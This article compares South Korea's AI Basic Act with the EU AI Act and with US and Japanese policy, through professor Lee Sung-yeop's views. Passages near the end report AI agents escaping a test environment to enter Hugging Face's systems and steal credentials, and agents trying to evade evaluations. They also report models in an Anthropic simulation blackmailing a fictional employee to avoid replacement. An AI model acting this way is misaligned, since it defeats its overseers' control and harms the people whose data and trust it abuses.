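# Lee Sung-yeop on South Korea's AI Basic Act and the EU, US and Japanese approaches

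## Who is Lee Sung-yeop, and what do the Korean and EU laws require?

Lee Sung-yeop (이성엽) is a South Korean professor of technology law who writes and speaks about how his country should regulate artificial intelligence. Much of his argument concerns the AI Basic Act, South Korea's framework law on AI, and how it compares with the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation, and with policy in the United States and Japan. The Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026. Both laws reserve their heaviest duties for uses of AI that could endanger people's safety or rights, and both apply to foreign companies. They differ a good deal in what they ban outright and in the penalties for violations.

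Lee entered the civil service through the 35th Administrative Examination and worked at the Ministry of Information and Communication, and later at the law firm Kim & Chang. Choi, in *The Korean Data Law and Policy Association to Hold the 1st Regular*, dates the examination to 1991, while The Asia Business Daily's June 2024 interview, *30% of the 16 Trillion KRW Global LegalTech Market to Receive Investment*, dates it to 1992. Since 2017 he has taught at Korea University's Graduate School of Management of Technology. He still held that post in September 2026, when he wrote a newspaper column about the debate over slowing frontier AI, 전자신문's *AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026). He was also the founding president of the Korea Data Law and Policy Association, a learned society that began in January 2020 and had about 100 active members that year, according to Kim, in *The First Step from IT Powerhouse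 to AI Powerhouse*.

Quotations from Lee need some checking, because English-language pages spell his name in at least four ways: Lee Sung-yeop, Lee Seong-yeop, Seongyeop Lee and Lee Sungyeob. The last spelling appears in a December 2025 photo caption in The Asia Business Daily, *Professor Lee Sungyeob of Korea University Graduate School of Technology Management Delivers*. Other Lees comment on the same law. The Lee whom Mulrenan (2026) quotes in *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* is Junho Lee, a partner at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee. The lawyer 이광욱 (Lee Kwang-wook, 2026) advises companies on how to comply in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*.

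In June 2023 the Technology Law Policy Center at Lee's university, Korea University, held a seminar with an internet industry association. Park Hee-jun of Yonsei University and Yoo Byung-jun of Seoul National University argued there against European-style rules. The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Competing Globally in AI, European-Style Regulations Not Suitable* attributes those views to Park and Yoo and does not mention Lee. In the 2024 interview, Lee favored "minimum regulation", with safety measures for high-risk AI and disclosure for generative AI, alongside support for industry.

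### The EU AI Act

Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) begins with the economic aim of improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of AI. To pursue this aim, the Act sorts AI by use into four risk tiers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* sets these tiers beside the Korean categories.

The top tier consists of prohibited practices, of which the 2024 text lists eight, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of the internet to build face databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next tier is high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, which is legal but carries the heaviest duties. For limited-risk AI, the main duty is transparency, which means telling people that they are dealing with AI or that AI made the content. Chatbots are the usual example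 because, as the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* explains, they carry a risk of impersonation or deceit. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is minimal-risk, and the Act does not regulate it.

A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already requires an outside assessor to check, as with many medical devices. Or it may pose a serious risk to health, safety or rights and appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Lawyers call Annex III systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, "stand-alone" high-risk AI because they are not part of a product that other safety law covers.

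Most of the obligations fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. It must run a risk management system, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, build in logging, inform the organisations that will use the system, allow for human oversight, and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity. The system also needs a conformity assessment and a CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU requirements. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards is presumed to comply.

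Deployers, the organisations that use the system, also have duties. Public authorities, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, must assess its effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. If a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 entitles that person to a clear explanation from the deployer.

General-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and can be used for many purposes, fall outside the four tiers and have separate rules. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a detailed summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties.

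Maximum fines run from €7.5 million to €35 million, or from 1% to 7% of worldwide turnover, depending on the violation. The percentage matters more for the largest firms, since 7% of €10 billion in turnover is €700 million.

### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the Korean law on 26 December 2024, consolidating 19 bills (OECD, *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). English sources often call it the AI Framework Act, because 기본법 can be translated as either "basic act" or "framework act". Judging by the article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Articles 13 to 26 cover research, training data, start-ups, skilled staff, data centres and other support for industry. Articles 31 to 36 cover the duties on business, which fits Mulrenan's count of six articles out of 43.

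Those duties bind "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop AI or offer products or services built on someone else's AI. Lee Kwang-wook gives the example of a retailer that becomes an operator by connecting an outside language model to its customer-service chatbot. A firm does not become an operator just because its staff summarise internal documents with generative AI.

High-impact AI is the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk tier, and Article 2(4) defines it by two conditions that must both hold. The system could seriously affect or endanger people's lives, bodily safety or basic rights, and its use falls in a listed field. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the fields as:

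- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- provision of health care
- medical devices
- nuclear materials
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments that weigh heavily on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- student assessment from early childhood to secondary school

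The final entry in the Korean list lets the government add fields by presidential decree, according to CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. The list covers much of Annex III, but not all of it. It has no separate entries for migration or the courts, though its entry for public decisions could arguably cover part of both. The scope of each field is also open to interpretation. Digital Today reports that the government currently counts self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above, meaning fully autonomous ones, and that the industry expects the scope to widen.

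An operator must check before launch whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for confirmation. If the system is high-impact, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, a plan for explaining the system's results, measures to protect users, human supervision, and records of all this. On paper, these requirements are close to those in the EU Act, which goes into far more technical detail. The requirement for impact assessments is weaker in Korea, where operators need only "make efforts" to carry them out, as the law firm Cooley notes.

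The transparency duty in Article 31 covers generative AI as well as high-impact AI. Anyone offering a product or service based on either must tell users so in advance, and generative output must carry a label readable by people or machines. Sound, images or video that people could mistake for the real thing need a clearer notice. Exceptions apply where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

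The Act adds safety duties for the most powerful systems, defined by the computing power used to train them. In a notice for the enforcement decree (the government rules that fill in the details of the statute), the ministry set out a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations of cumulative training compute. Operators of systems above it may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry. The EU Act presumes systemic risk in a general-purpose model from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean figure, so the Korean rule covers fewer models.

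Foreign firms without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative if they exceed any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, revenue from AI services of 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year. The representative answers the government's inquiries and handles safety reports. Korean companies have complained that the thresholds favour smaller foreign rivals, since the law covers domestic operators of every size.

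The maximum fine in South Korea is 30 million won, about $21,000. The EU's highest fixed-sum fine is more than 1,700 times as large, based on the Future of Privacy Forum's currency conversions. Cooley lists only three grounds for a Korean fine: failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative, and defying a corrective order or an inspection. A company that neglects its human supervision or its risk plan would therefore seem to face a fine only if it refuses a ministry order to fix the problem. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, which is probably the more serious sanction for a large firm.

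Even these fines are on hold. The ministry announced a one-year grace period from January 2026, and by May it had imposed no penalties under the Act, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at Bae, Kim & Lee. In the 2020 interview with Kim, Lee Sung-yeop had hoped for a similar grace period of six months to a year after Korea's new data laws took effect.

### What the Korean law leaves out

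The AI Basic Act does not prohibit any use of AI. It has no equivalent of the EU's Article 5, and Sönke Lund, a lawyer whom Mulrenan interviewed, also says it has no blanket prohibition. Emotion recognition in job interviews, which is illegal in the EU, would most likely count as high-impact AI in Korea, and the operator could keep selling it with a risk plan and a human supervisor. A practice outside the listed fields might be subject only to the transparency duty, or to no duty under the Act.

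Other Korean laws fill part of the gap. The Personal Information Protection Act treats some biometric data as sensitive. Since March 2024, it has also let people ask for an explanation or human review of fully automated decisions, and refuse those that materially affect them. Criminal law can apply to harmful deepfakes. Some practices on the EU's list of prohibited practices may therefore be illegal in Korea too, but regulators and courts have to find any prohibition outside the AI Basic Act.

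The Act also has no conformity assessment or CE mark, so a high-impact system can go on sale without a comparable check. In Mulrenan's article, Markus Beham, a law professor in Frankfurt, criticizes the Korean law on the grounds that any AI regulation should give individuals some form of redress, and says it is more about building institutions than setting substantive rules.

| | AI Basic Act (South Korea) | EU AI Act |
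|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | None | Eight in the 2024 text |
| Category with the heaviest duties | High-impact AI: ten named fields, more by decree | High-risk AI: certain regulated products, plus eight areas in Annex III |
| Conformity assessment | No | Yes, with CE mark |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
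| Heaviest duties apply from | January 2026, with fines on hold for a year | December 2027 for stand-alone systems |

### Where both laws stand in late 2026

The EU Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 February 2025 for the prohibitions, 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models and penalties, and 2 August 2026 as the "original" date for most of the rest. Lee Kwang-wook reports that an amendment known as the digital omnibus has moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk AI, including systems used in hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027. The transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content have applied since 2 August 2026, as planned.

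South Korea's supposedly lighter law is currently further along than the EU's. A company that sells hiring software in Seoul already has duties for high-impact AI, though it cannot yet be fined. The corresponding European duties do not begin for another year.

South Korea has meanwhile amended its Act, mostly to promote AI. The National Assembly passed the changes on 30 December 2025, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026); DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* dates the vote to 31 December. Some changes, such as the reorganisation of the national AI committee under the president, took effect with the Act in January 2026. The others followed on 21 July 2026 with a revised enforcement decree. They encourage public bodies to adopt AI, create a procedure for confirming which AI products get priority in public procurement, and require policymakers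 to hear groups that have trouble using AI. The draft decree included job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region among those groups.

The law may change further. Members of the Assembly filed nine more bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, and seven had gone to committee by 7 August, according to the reporter 안세준 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party wants the state to designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would make companies set in advance what an AI agent may do. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would extend high-impact AI to systems that assign work and manage staff, which would bring the Korean category closer to Annex III. Kim Woo-young, also of the Democratic Party, would instead loosen the labelling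 rule to exempt simple editing such as colour correction. None of the bills that 안세준 describes would add a list of prohibited uses.

The government wants other AI legislation to follow the AI Basic Act. On 6 November Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee, promised common guidelines, centred on the Act, for ministries that write or revise their own laws, according to 조벼리 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화*. Ha said the aim was consistency, so that companies can predict the rules and the public can feel safe.

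## How does Lee compare the Korean Act with the EU's risk tiers?

There is no known tier-by-tier comparison by Lee of the Korean Act and the EU AI Act. His fullest known statement on AI legislation is four sentences long, from a June 2024 interview, and he does not name the EU AI Act in it. A partial comparison is still possible because he uses the EU's category of high-risk AI and asks for duties that resemble the EU's transparency tier.

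### The June 2024 interview

Law Times, a Korean newspaper for lawyers, interviewed Lee shortly before a conference on legal technology in Seoul, where he was to give a congratulatory speech. Most of the questions were about software for lawyers. The EU had just adopted its AI Act, and the Korean Assembly passed its own six months later.

Asked what direction Korean legislation should take, Lee said that Korea had concentrated on promoting the AI industry and had treated ethics codes and guidelines as sufficient regulation, according to the English version published by the Asia Business Daily. He said the industry's competitiveness now looked vulnerable, so it needed legal support "promptly". He also wanted the law to impose "minimum regulation" that would make high-risk AI safe and reliable and require companies to tell people about their use of generative AI.

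As an argument, this runs roughly as follows:

1. Korea has promoted AI through policy and left the risks to soft norms, which bind nobody.
2. Korean AI companies are in a weak competitive position, so support for them needs a basis in statute, and soon.
3. High-risk AI needs reliability and safety measures, and people should know when they are dealing with generative AI.
4. Korea should therefore pass a law that supports the industry and imposes those duties as a minimum.

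The second premise explains why Lee wanted a statute to promote AI, but not why guidelines were no longer enough for high-risk AI. He gives no separate reason for that and may have thought it obvious. He may also have believed that people buy more AI when they trust it. That is a common argument for this kind of law, but he does not make it in the interview.

"Minimum regulation" is also ambiguous. It could mean the least that any decent law must contain, or the most that the state should impose. The second reading is more likely because the phrase appears alongside a plea for quick support for industry.

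On that reading, Lee accepts the middle two of the EU's four tiers, which impose heavier duties on risky uses and require transparency. He would presumably leave out the list of prohibited practices, the conformity assessment and the fines based on turnover. This is an inference, because he does not argue against any of them in the interview and Law Times did not ask him about them.

Lee's remarks on legal technology suggest how he thinks a statute can help an industry. He said a speaker at the conference would urge legislators to define quickly which legal technology is permissible and to protect consumers within those limits. The Korean Bar Association's disciplinary cases and lawsuits had kept companies from serving users well. This was the other speaker's argument, but it has the same structure as Lee's own answer on AI, in which the law defines what companies may do and gives some protection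 to the people affected.

### After the Act passed

The Act of December 2024 comes close to what Lee had asked for. It supports industry, puts safety duties on a class of risky systems, requires disclosure for generative AI and bans nothing. 양승엽 (Yang Seung-yeop) divides AI laws into a European type, built around basic rights, and an American type, built around industry. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, 양 (2025) describes the Korean Act as a mixture of the two that leans towards industry.

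The Act uses the term "high-impact AI" rather than Lee Sung-yeop's "high-risk AI". The lawmaker Lee Hae-min proposed the Act's term, according to Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. The Act's method is still close to the EU's, because the heaviest duties depend mainly on the field in which someone uses the system.

Lee Sung-yeop's next known involvement was a seminar he planned on the draft rules that the government had released under the Act on 8 September 2025. He moderated a panel there on 25 September. The hosts included the Korean Association for Information Law, of which he was then president, and his former employer, Kim & Chang. In Asia Business Daily's *Kim & Chang to Host Seminar on Subordinate Legislation*, Lee calls the event a chance to discuss the detailed provisions in depth and improve understanding between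 industry and policymakers, but he takes no position on the EU model.

Other people gave the presentations. Jung Wonjun of the Korea Legislation Research Institute gave the overview, and the Kim & Chang lawyers Ma Kyungtae and Kim Yujin covered high-impact AI, transparency and sanctions. Their assessments are not evidence of Lee's views. The announced panel included Google Korea, Naver, the ministry and the Assembly's research service, but no consumer or civil-rights group.

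In June 2026, after the Act had taken effect, two learned societies held a seminar to launch *인공지능법 연구* ("Studies in AI Law"), a book with 31 expert contributors (남궁, *AI 기본법 쟁점 짚는다…정보통신법학회, 16일 인공지능법 연구 세미나*, 2026). The programme included high-impact AI and transparency (서울신문, *한국정보통신법학회·한국데이터인공지능법정책학회 공동 세미나*, 2026). Judging by its name, one of the hosts may be the successor to the data-law association that Lee founded, but that alone would not show what he thinks of the Act.

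In his September 2026 column for 전자신문, Lee described a different danger. He wrote that during an OpenAI security test that May, AI agents stole the credentials of users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He also wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was in effect regarded as the start of the artificial general intelligence era, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

The risk tiers fit such incidents poorly because they sort AI by its use, and an agent that breaks out of a test is dangerous whether its owner meant it for banking or for writing software. Both laws deal with the most powerful models separately, through thresholds of computing power. If Lee's concern about frontier AI has changed his view of regulation, the change would probably show first in his view of those thresholds. He is not known to have withdrawn, revised or reaffirmed "minimum regulation" since 2024.

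### A loan application under both laws

Suppose a software company sells a system that scores loan applicants, and a bank uses it to accept or refuse customers in Seoul and Frankfurt.

The system is normally legal in both cities. In Frankfurt, the two companies must stay clear of the EU's ban on social scoring, which could cover a score that penalised applicants for behaviour in an unrelated part of their lives. The Korean Act has no such limit, so any objection in Seoul would have to rest on another law, such as the one on personal data.

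Both laws list loan screening among the uses that face stricter rules, though Annex III of the EU Act makes an exception for detecting fraud. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table EU AI Act South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) gives the Korean wording as "employment and loan screening". Under the Korean Act, the operator also has to consider how much the system affects the outcome. Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer who advises companies on compliance, says a closer review is needed where AI makes the decision about a person or strongly influences it. A system that refuses applicants would very likely fall under the stricter rules. The company can ask the ministry to confirm this through a procedure separate from the new one for AI products in public procurement.

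In Frankfurt, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, and each has its own duties. In Seoul, the software company is clearly an AI business operator, but the bank may not be. Internal use alone does not make a firm an operator, so the bank might argue that it sells loans and only uses the score internally. The applicant could answer that the bank is offering a service that runs on AI. If the bank's argument succeeded, most of the Act's duties would apply only to the software company, and the bank would have few or none, even though it is the one refusing the loan.

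Before launch, the European provider must carry out a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database, besides meeting the other high-risk duties. For credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside inspection, so the difference from Korea is smaller than the term "conformity assessment" suggests. But the provider must declare that the system complies, and it can be fined if that is untrue. The bank must then assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system.

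The Korean operator must fulfil the duties in Article 34, such as the risk plan and human supervision, but need only try to assess the impact. Lee Kwang-wook adds that companies should in practice check whether they can trace the reasons for a decision and whether the system is biased against particular groups.

If a bank in Frankfurt refuses a loan applicant, it will have to give them a clear explanation of the part the AI system played, even if an employee made the final decision. In Seoul, the applicant's stronger rights come from laws other than the AI Basic Act. The data protection law gives a right to an explanation or human review only for fully automated decisions, so a loan officer's signature might be enough to remove it. Korea's Credit Information Act also lets people ask about automated credit assessments and have wrong data corrected. Considering only the AI Basic Act would therefore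 understate the Korean applicant's protection.

An EU provider that neglects its high-risk duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Korean ministry can fine an operator directly for failing to tell users about the AI, but apparently can't fine it for neglecting human supervision unless it defies an order. The disclosure half of Lee's minimum therefore has a more direct penalty than the safety half, which is odd because the safety half deals with the more serious harm.

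The Korean duties already apply, while the Frankfurt bank and its supplier have until December 2027 to comply with the EU rules. Makers of regulated products with high-risk AI built in have until August 2028, according to 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*. Song also reports an estimated compliance cost of €29,300 per system per year. That sum would hardly matter to a large bank, but it might to a start-up with one product and few customers, which gives some support to Lee's worry about weak domestic companies.

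### Is the minimum enough?

Jungmi Bang of Myongji University, writing in the journal *Laws*, agrees with Lee that a law should promote innovation but argues that the EU provides greater legal certainty, because it lists high-risk sectors directly and makes conformity assessments compulsory. The loan example is easy to classify because both laws name it. Software that ranks existing borrowers for a phone call about late payments is harder, because its maker in Seoul would have to judge whether the effect on a borrower's rights was significant.

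Industry has also complained about this vagueness. A group of 65 experts sought amendments in early 2025, partly because the Act places duties on companies through ambiguous terms such as "high-impact AI", according to Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. In July 2026, six months after the Act took effect, the newspaper Edaily reported that companies were still raising the criteria for high-impact AI as an issue. The disclosure rules have a similar problem. 안 reports that a bill from Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party would make developers responsible for machine-readable labels and the companies that run the services responsible for visible ones.

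This is a problem for Lee's second premise. A short list of duties helps a small company only if the company can tell whether they apply. If it has to pay a lawyer or wait for the ministry to find out, it loses some of the saving.

As a remedy, Bang proposes core criteria in the statute, regular re-evaluation with parliamentary oversight, compulsory enforcement in phases, and a presumption that companies following approved standards comply. Lee could accept much of this without giving up "minimum regulation". The phases resemble the grace period he wanted for the data laws in 2020, and the presumption would save companies work.

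Lee might find it harder to agree with Bang about timing. Bang's August 2026 column for ZDNet Korea argues that the completeness of AI regulation matters more than its speed, whereas Lee wanted legal support for industry quickly. Korea's experience gives Bang some support, because the Assembly amended the Act before it had even taken effect and members filed nine more bills the following summer. But the EU wrote a far more detailed law and still had to postpone its main duties, so taking longer over the text would not necessarily have spared Korea the amendments.

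Markus Beham's rights-based criticism is relevant to the third premise. In Mulrenan's article, he complains that the Act offers individuals too little redress. The loan example mostly supports this, because the applicant has to seek a remedy under other laws while the ministry deals with the company. In the 2024 interview, Lee says AI will improve ordinary people's access to justice. He does not discuss what people should be able to do when an AI system has treated them unfairly.

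Sangchul Park attributes the weakness to the ministry's rulemaking. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), Park argues that the Act started as an EU-style law covering all sectors, and that the Ministry of Science and ICT then used its rulemaking power to move it away from a safety-centred design without amending the statute. The high compute threshold and the pause on fines fit that account, although a pause can also simply give companies time to prepare. Park's argument is a problem for anyone who wanted binding duties because guidelines were too weak, since the ministry can decide how much the statute's safety duties require and when to enforce them.

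No reply from Lee to Bang, Beham or Park was found, so his response has to be inferred from what he said in 2024. His premises would let him defend the absence of prohibitions and conformity assessments as an acceptable drawback of helping a vulnerable industry. He would find it harder to defend safety duties that the ministry never enforces, because in practice they would differ little from the guidelines he had said Korea relied on before. He would therefore have reason to side with the critics if the grace period kept being extended.

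## What does Lee take from the United States and Japan, and how does he argue about competition and global standards?

Lee has cited American and Japanese practice in only one known argument, about software for lawyers. He is not known to have commented publicly on AI legislation in either country, or on whose rules should become the global standard. Most of his known comments on competition date from September 2026, when the heads of leading American AI companies proposed slowing the development of the most powerful models.

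### American and Japanese policy in late 2026

The United States regulates AI mostly by sector or context, which Park contrasts with Korea's single framework law. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, 전수봉 (2025) connects this to a wider shift from regulation to industrial promotion that had also reached some European countries.

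State governments have been more active. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs a Korean non-profit on AI ethics, told the news site Pressian in December 2026 that some states restrict what chatbots may show children and how long children may use them. He said New York State also keeps AI out of elementary and middle school lessons. But in December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

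The US government regulates AI lightly at home but has sometimes restricted foreign customers' access to American models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. 김 (2026) writes in *AI 주권, 흩어진 GPU로는 지킬 수 없다* that the Korea Internet & Security Agency and several Korean chip and telecom companies lost access overnight. The department lifted the controls after 18 days.

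Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act is much lighter than the EU and Korean laws, with no risk tiers and no fines. It creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to draw up a national AI plan. Businesses must cooperate with government policy, and the state can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance to those responsible. A Japanese company that sells hiring software therefore has no duties like Korea's on risk plans and human supervision, although Japan's privacy and employment laws still apply to it.

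Korea's legal burden falls between those of Japan and the EU. The United States is harder to place because the burden there varies by state and product.

### Lee's remarks on legal technology

In the June 2024 interview that The Asia Business Daily published in English, Lee called Korea a beginner in legal technology. He said that six of the nine legal technology companies worth over $1 billion were American and one was Japanese. He also said that the United States, Germany and Japan had given the industry institutional support, and that Korea should look at how the legal profession in those countries had revised its rules to encourage innovation and improve people's access to justice.

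Lee gave no example of such a revision, but a likely one is the guidance Japan's Ministry of Justice issued in August 2023 on when contract-review software complies with the law reserving legal work for attorneys. This kind of guidance removes a legal risk for the companies without setting any standard for the AI itself. Lee also mentioned in the interview that American legal technology grew through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties exchange documents, but he was summarising another speaker's talk.

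Lee's choice of countries fits poorly with the usual contrast between American freedom and European regulation. Germany, an EU member, applies the EU AI Act, yet he lists it with the United States and Japan as a country ahead of Korea. He was interested in whether a state had opened a closed profession to new services, which a state can do under strict AI rules or none. His remarks are weak evidence that he wants Korea to adopt American or Japanese AI law.

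### The June 2023 seminar

People other than Lee argued for an American model at a seminar that his university center held with the Korea Internet Corporations Association on 28 June 2023. The seminar was mainly about data and online platforms. Korean authorities were then considering a platform law inspired by the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms in advance instead of waiting for them to break competition law.

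Park Hee-jun, an industrial engineer at Yonsei University, argued that Europe keeps making rules because its platform and data companies are weak and it wants to protect its industry. He said Korea has a home market and competitive firms, so it needs "a U.S.-style approach with almost no regulations". Yoo Byung-jun of Seoul National University's business school said Korea was one of the few countries after the United States and China competing in web portals and AI, and should reconsider European standards. He also opposed making platforms disclose their algorithms, because he doubted officials could do much with them and feared the technology would leak.

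Kim Jik-dong of the Personal Information Protection Commission disagreed. He said very large models take so much time and money to train that it is better to prepare in advance than to overturn things later. He cited Iruda, a Korean chatbot that its developer withdrew in 2021 after complaints about hateful remarks and the use of private messages. He argued that if the state relied only on rules applied after the event, users could become anxious and the market could shrink. Kim Hyun-soo of the Platform Policy Research Center also wanted rules in advance, so that businesses could take their data with them when they change platforms.

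The Asia Business Daily reports that the experts unanimously saw regulation as an obstacle, which seems to conflict with what those two speakers said. The center's role as a host does not show that Lee agreed with anyone.

Park Hee-jun's explanation fits the Digital Markets Act better than the EU AI Act. Most of the platforms that the Digital Markets Act covers are American, so European rivals could plausibly gain from it. The AI Act's high-risk duties also bind European companies, and the EU has since postponed them. If those duties mainly protected weak European firms, postponing them would hurt those firms.

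Lee's own argument also starts from the opposite premise to Park and Yoo's. They said Korea could do without European rules because its companies were competitive. A year later, Lee said the industry's competitiveness looked vulnerable and asked for a law to support it. By Park's logic, a vulnerable industry would be a reason for protective regulation. Lee could still argue that duties should be light because weak companies can least afford compliance, but that differs from the argument made at the seminar.

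### Lee on the slowdown debate

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI, the most capable models. Two days later Lee told the news site iNews24 that a slowdown would have little effect on Korean model development, because Korean models had not reached the level that worried companies abroad. He said it might even give Korea a chance to narrow the gap. But weaker competition could also reduce demand for data centres and hardware. If demand for graphics processors fell, demand for memory might fall too, including the high-bandwidth chips used with those processors.

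So Korea could gain as a developer of models and lose as a supplier of chips. Lee did not say which effect would be larger. In the same article, Choi Byung-ho of Korea University's AI research institute rejected the idea that Korea would lose as a chip supplier. He said that research on safety and on keeping models under human control also needs a great deal of computing power, so demand for Korean memory might even rise. Who is right depends on how companies would use the processors they no longer needed for making models more capable, and Amodei's proposal alone does not settle that.

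In his remarks on catching up, Lee applies the idea of regulatory competition to restraint by the leaders, suggesting that the gap may close if American companies hold back and Korean ones do not. Others argued more openly that Korea would fall behind if it alone held back. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote on 16 September that Korea was in no position to slow down, and that easing off was different for a leading country than for one trying to catch up, according to 안. At a government seminar on 1 October, Kim Sung-hoon, head of the AI company Upstage, said a Korean slowdown could make the gap with the big American companies permanent and deepen dependence on them. He wanted Korea to first acquire AI that can improve itself and consider pacing afterwards, according to 서효빈's report.

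The problem with Kim's order of steps is that if every country that is behind waits to catch up before adopting safeguards, the leaders have less reason to stop, and the safeguards come after the dangerous systems.

Lee's column of 27 September in 전자신문 (Electronic Times) discusses whether an AI slowdown is needed and whether it is feasible. He gives Amodei's two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up AI research, and AI agents have attacked targets that nobody told them to attack or have tried to get around their evaluations. Lee adds that in July 2026 several agents evaded the controls of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. He also cites a simulated experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, in which models from several companies blackmailed a fictional employee or leaked sensitive information to avoid being replaced. He notes GPT-6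 Astra's score of 99.9% at its best setting on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, as evidence of AI's growing ability.

Lee also writes that the industry is divided. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed sympathy with Amodei, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed or doubted a coordinated slowdown. Microsoft proposed that AI should obey human correction and shutdown commands whether or not development slows. The division affects whether a slowdown is feasible, because a company that pauses while Meta continues may lose its lead without making the world much safer.

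The column treats the danger as serious, while the telephone interview, which was about the effect on Korean industry, did not. The two are compatible, because a country can gain from its rivals' caution and still have good reason to fear the systems those rivals are building.

### Does a lighter law help Korean companies?

A lighter law lowers costs for every company that sells in Korea, including Google and OpenAI. It gives a domestic firm an advantage over them only if compliance is a greater burden for that firm. That is likely for a start-up but less likely for Naver, which has a large legal staff.

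Korean business has not regarded the AI Basic Act as light regulation. The Korea Internet Corporations Association, co-host of the 2023 seminar, asked the Assembly in February 2025 to bring in the support provisions first and phase in the duties over two to three years. Its chairman, Park Seong-ho, said in Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* that Korea would be the first country to apply such rules in full and that this could burden the whole industry. The pause on fines is shorter than the phase-in the association requested, but because of it, the Act's first ten months provide little evidence of whether the law harms or helps companies.

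Kim Jik-dong's argument about frightened users is harder to test, but it identifies a drawback of light rules that their supporters tend to omit. 전수봉 found that companies welcomed the Act for reducing legal uncertainty, even as they feared a broad reading of "high-impact AI". But members of the current Assembly have filed 477 AI-related bills, at more than four times the previous Assembly's monthly rate, according to figures that 조 reports from Ha Jung-woo of the national AI strategy committee. With so many bills pending, a start-up cannot be confident that the short Korean statute will still be short in two years.

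### Do foreign firms carry the same burden?

On paper, the same rules mostly apply to foreign and Korean companies, and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* warns American companies of new compliance requirements. Enforcement differs, however. A foreign company below the thresholds for appointing a local representative has the same duty as a Korean company to label its output, but the ministry has nobody in Seoul to question. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, reports that local firms complain of carrying the heavier burden.

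Lowering the duties would narrow this gap, since there would be less to evade. Stronger enforcement against foreign firms would also narrow it, but would strain diplomatic relations. Mok sees friction between the Korean Act and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the export controls of June showed how quickly Washington can cut Korean users off from American models. In his known remarks on competition, Lee does not address this kind of pressure, which does not depend on how strict Korean law is.

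### Must exporters follow EU rules anyway?

Korean companies that sell AI systems in the EU must comply with the EU Act, whatever Korean law requires. For example, a company that supplies hiring software to an employer in Munich will need the EU conformity assessment and CE mark from December 2027. The Act also covers foreign providers whose system runs elsewhere but whose output is used in the EU.

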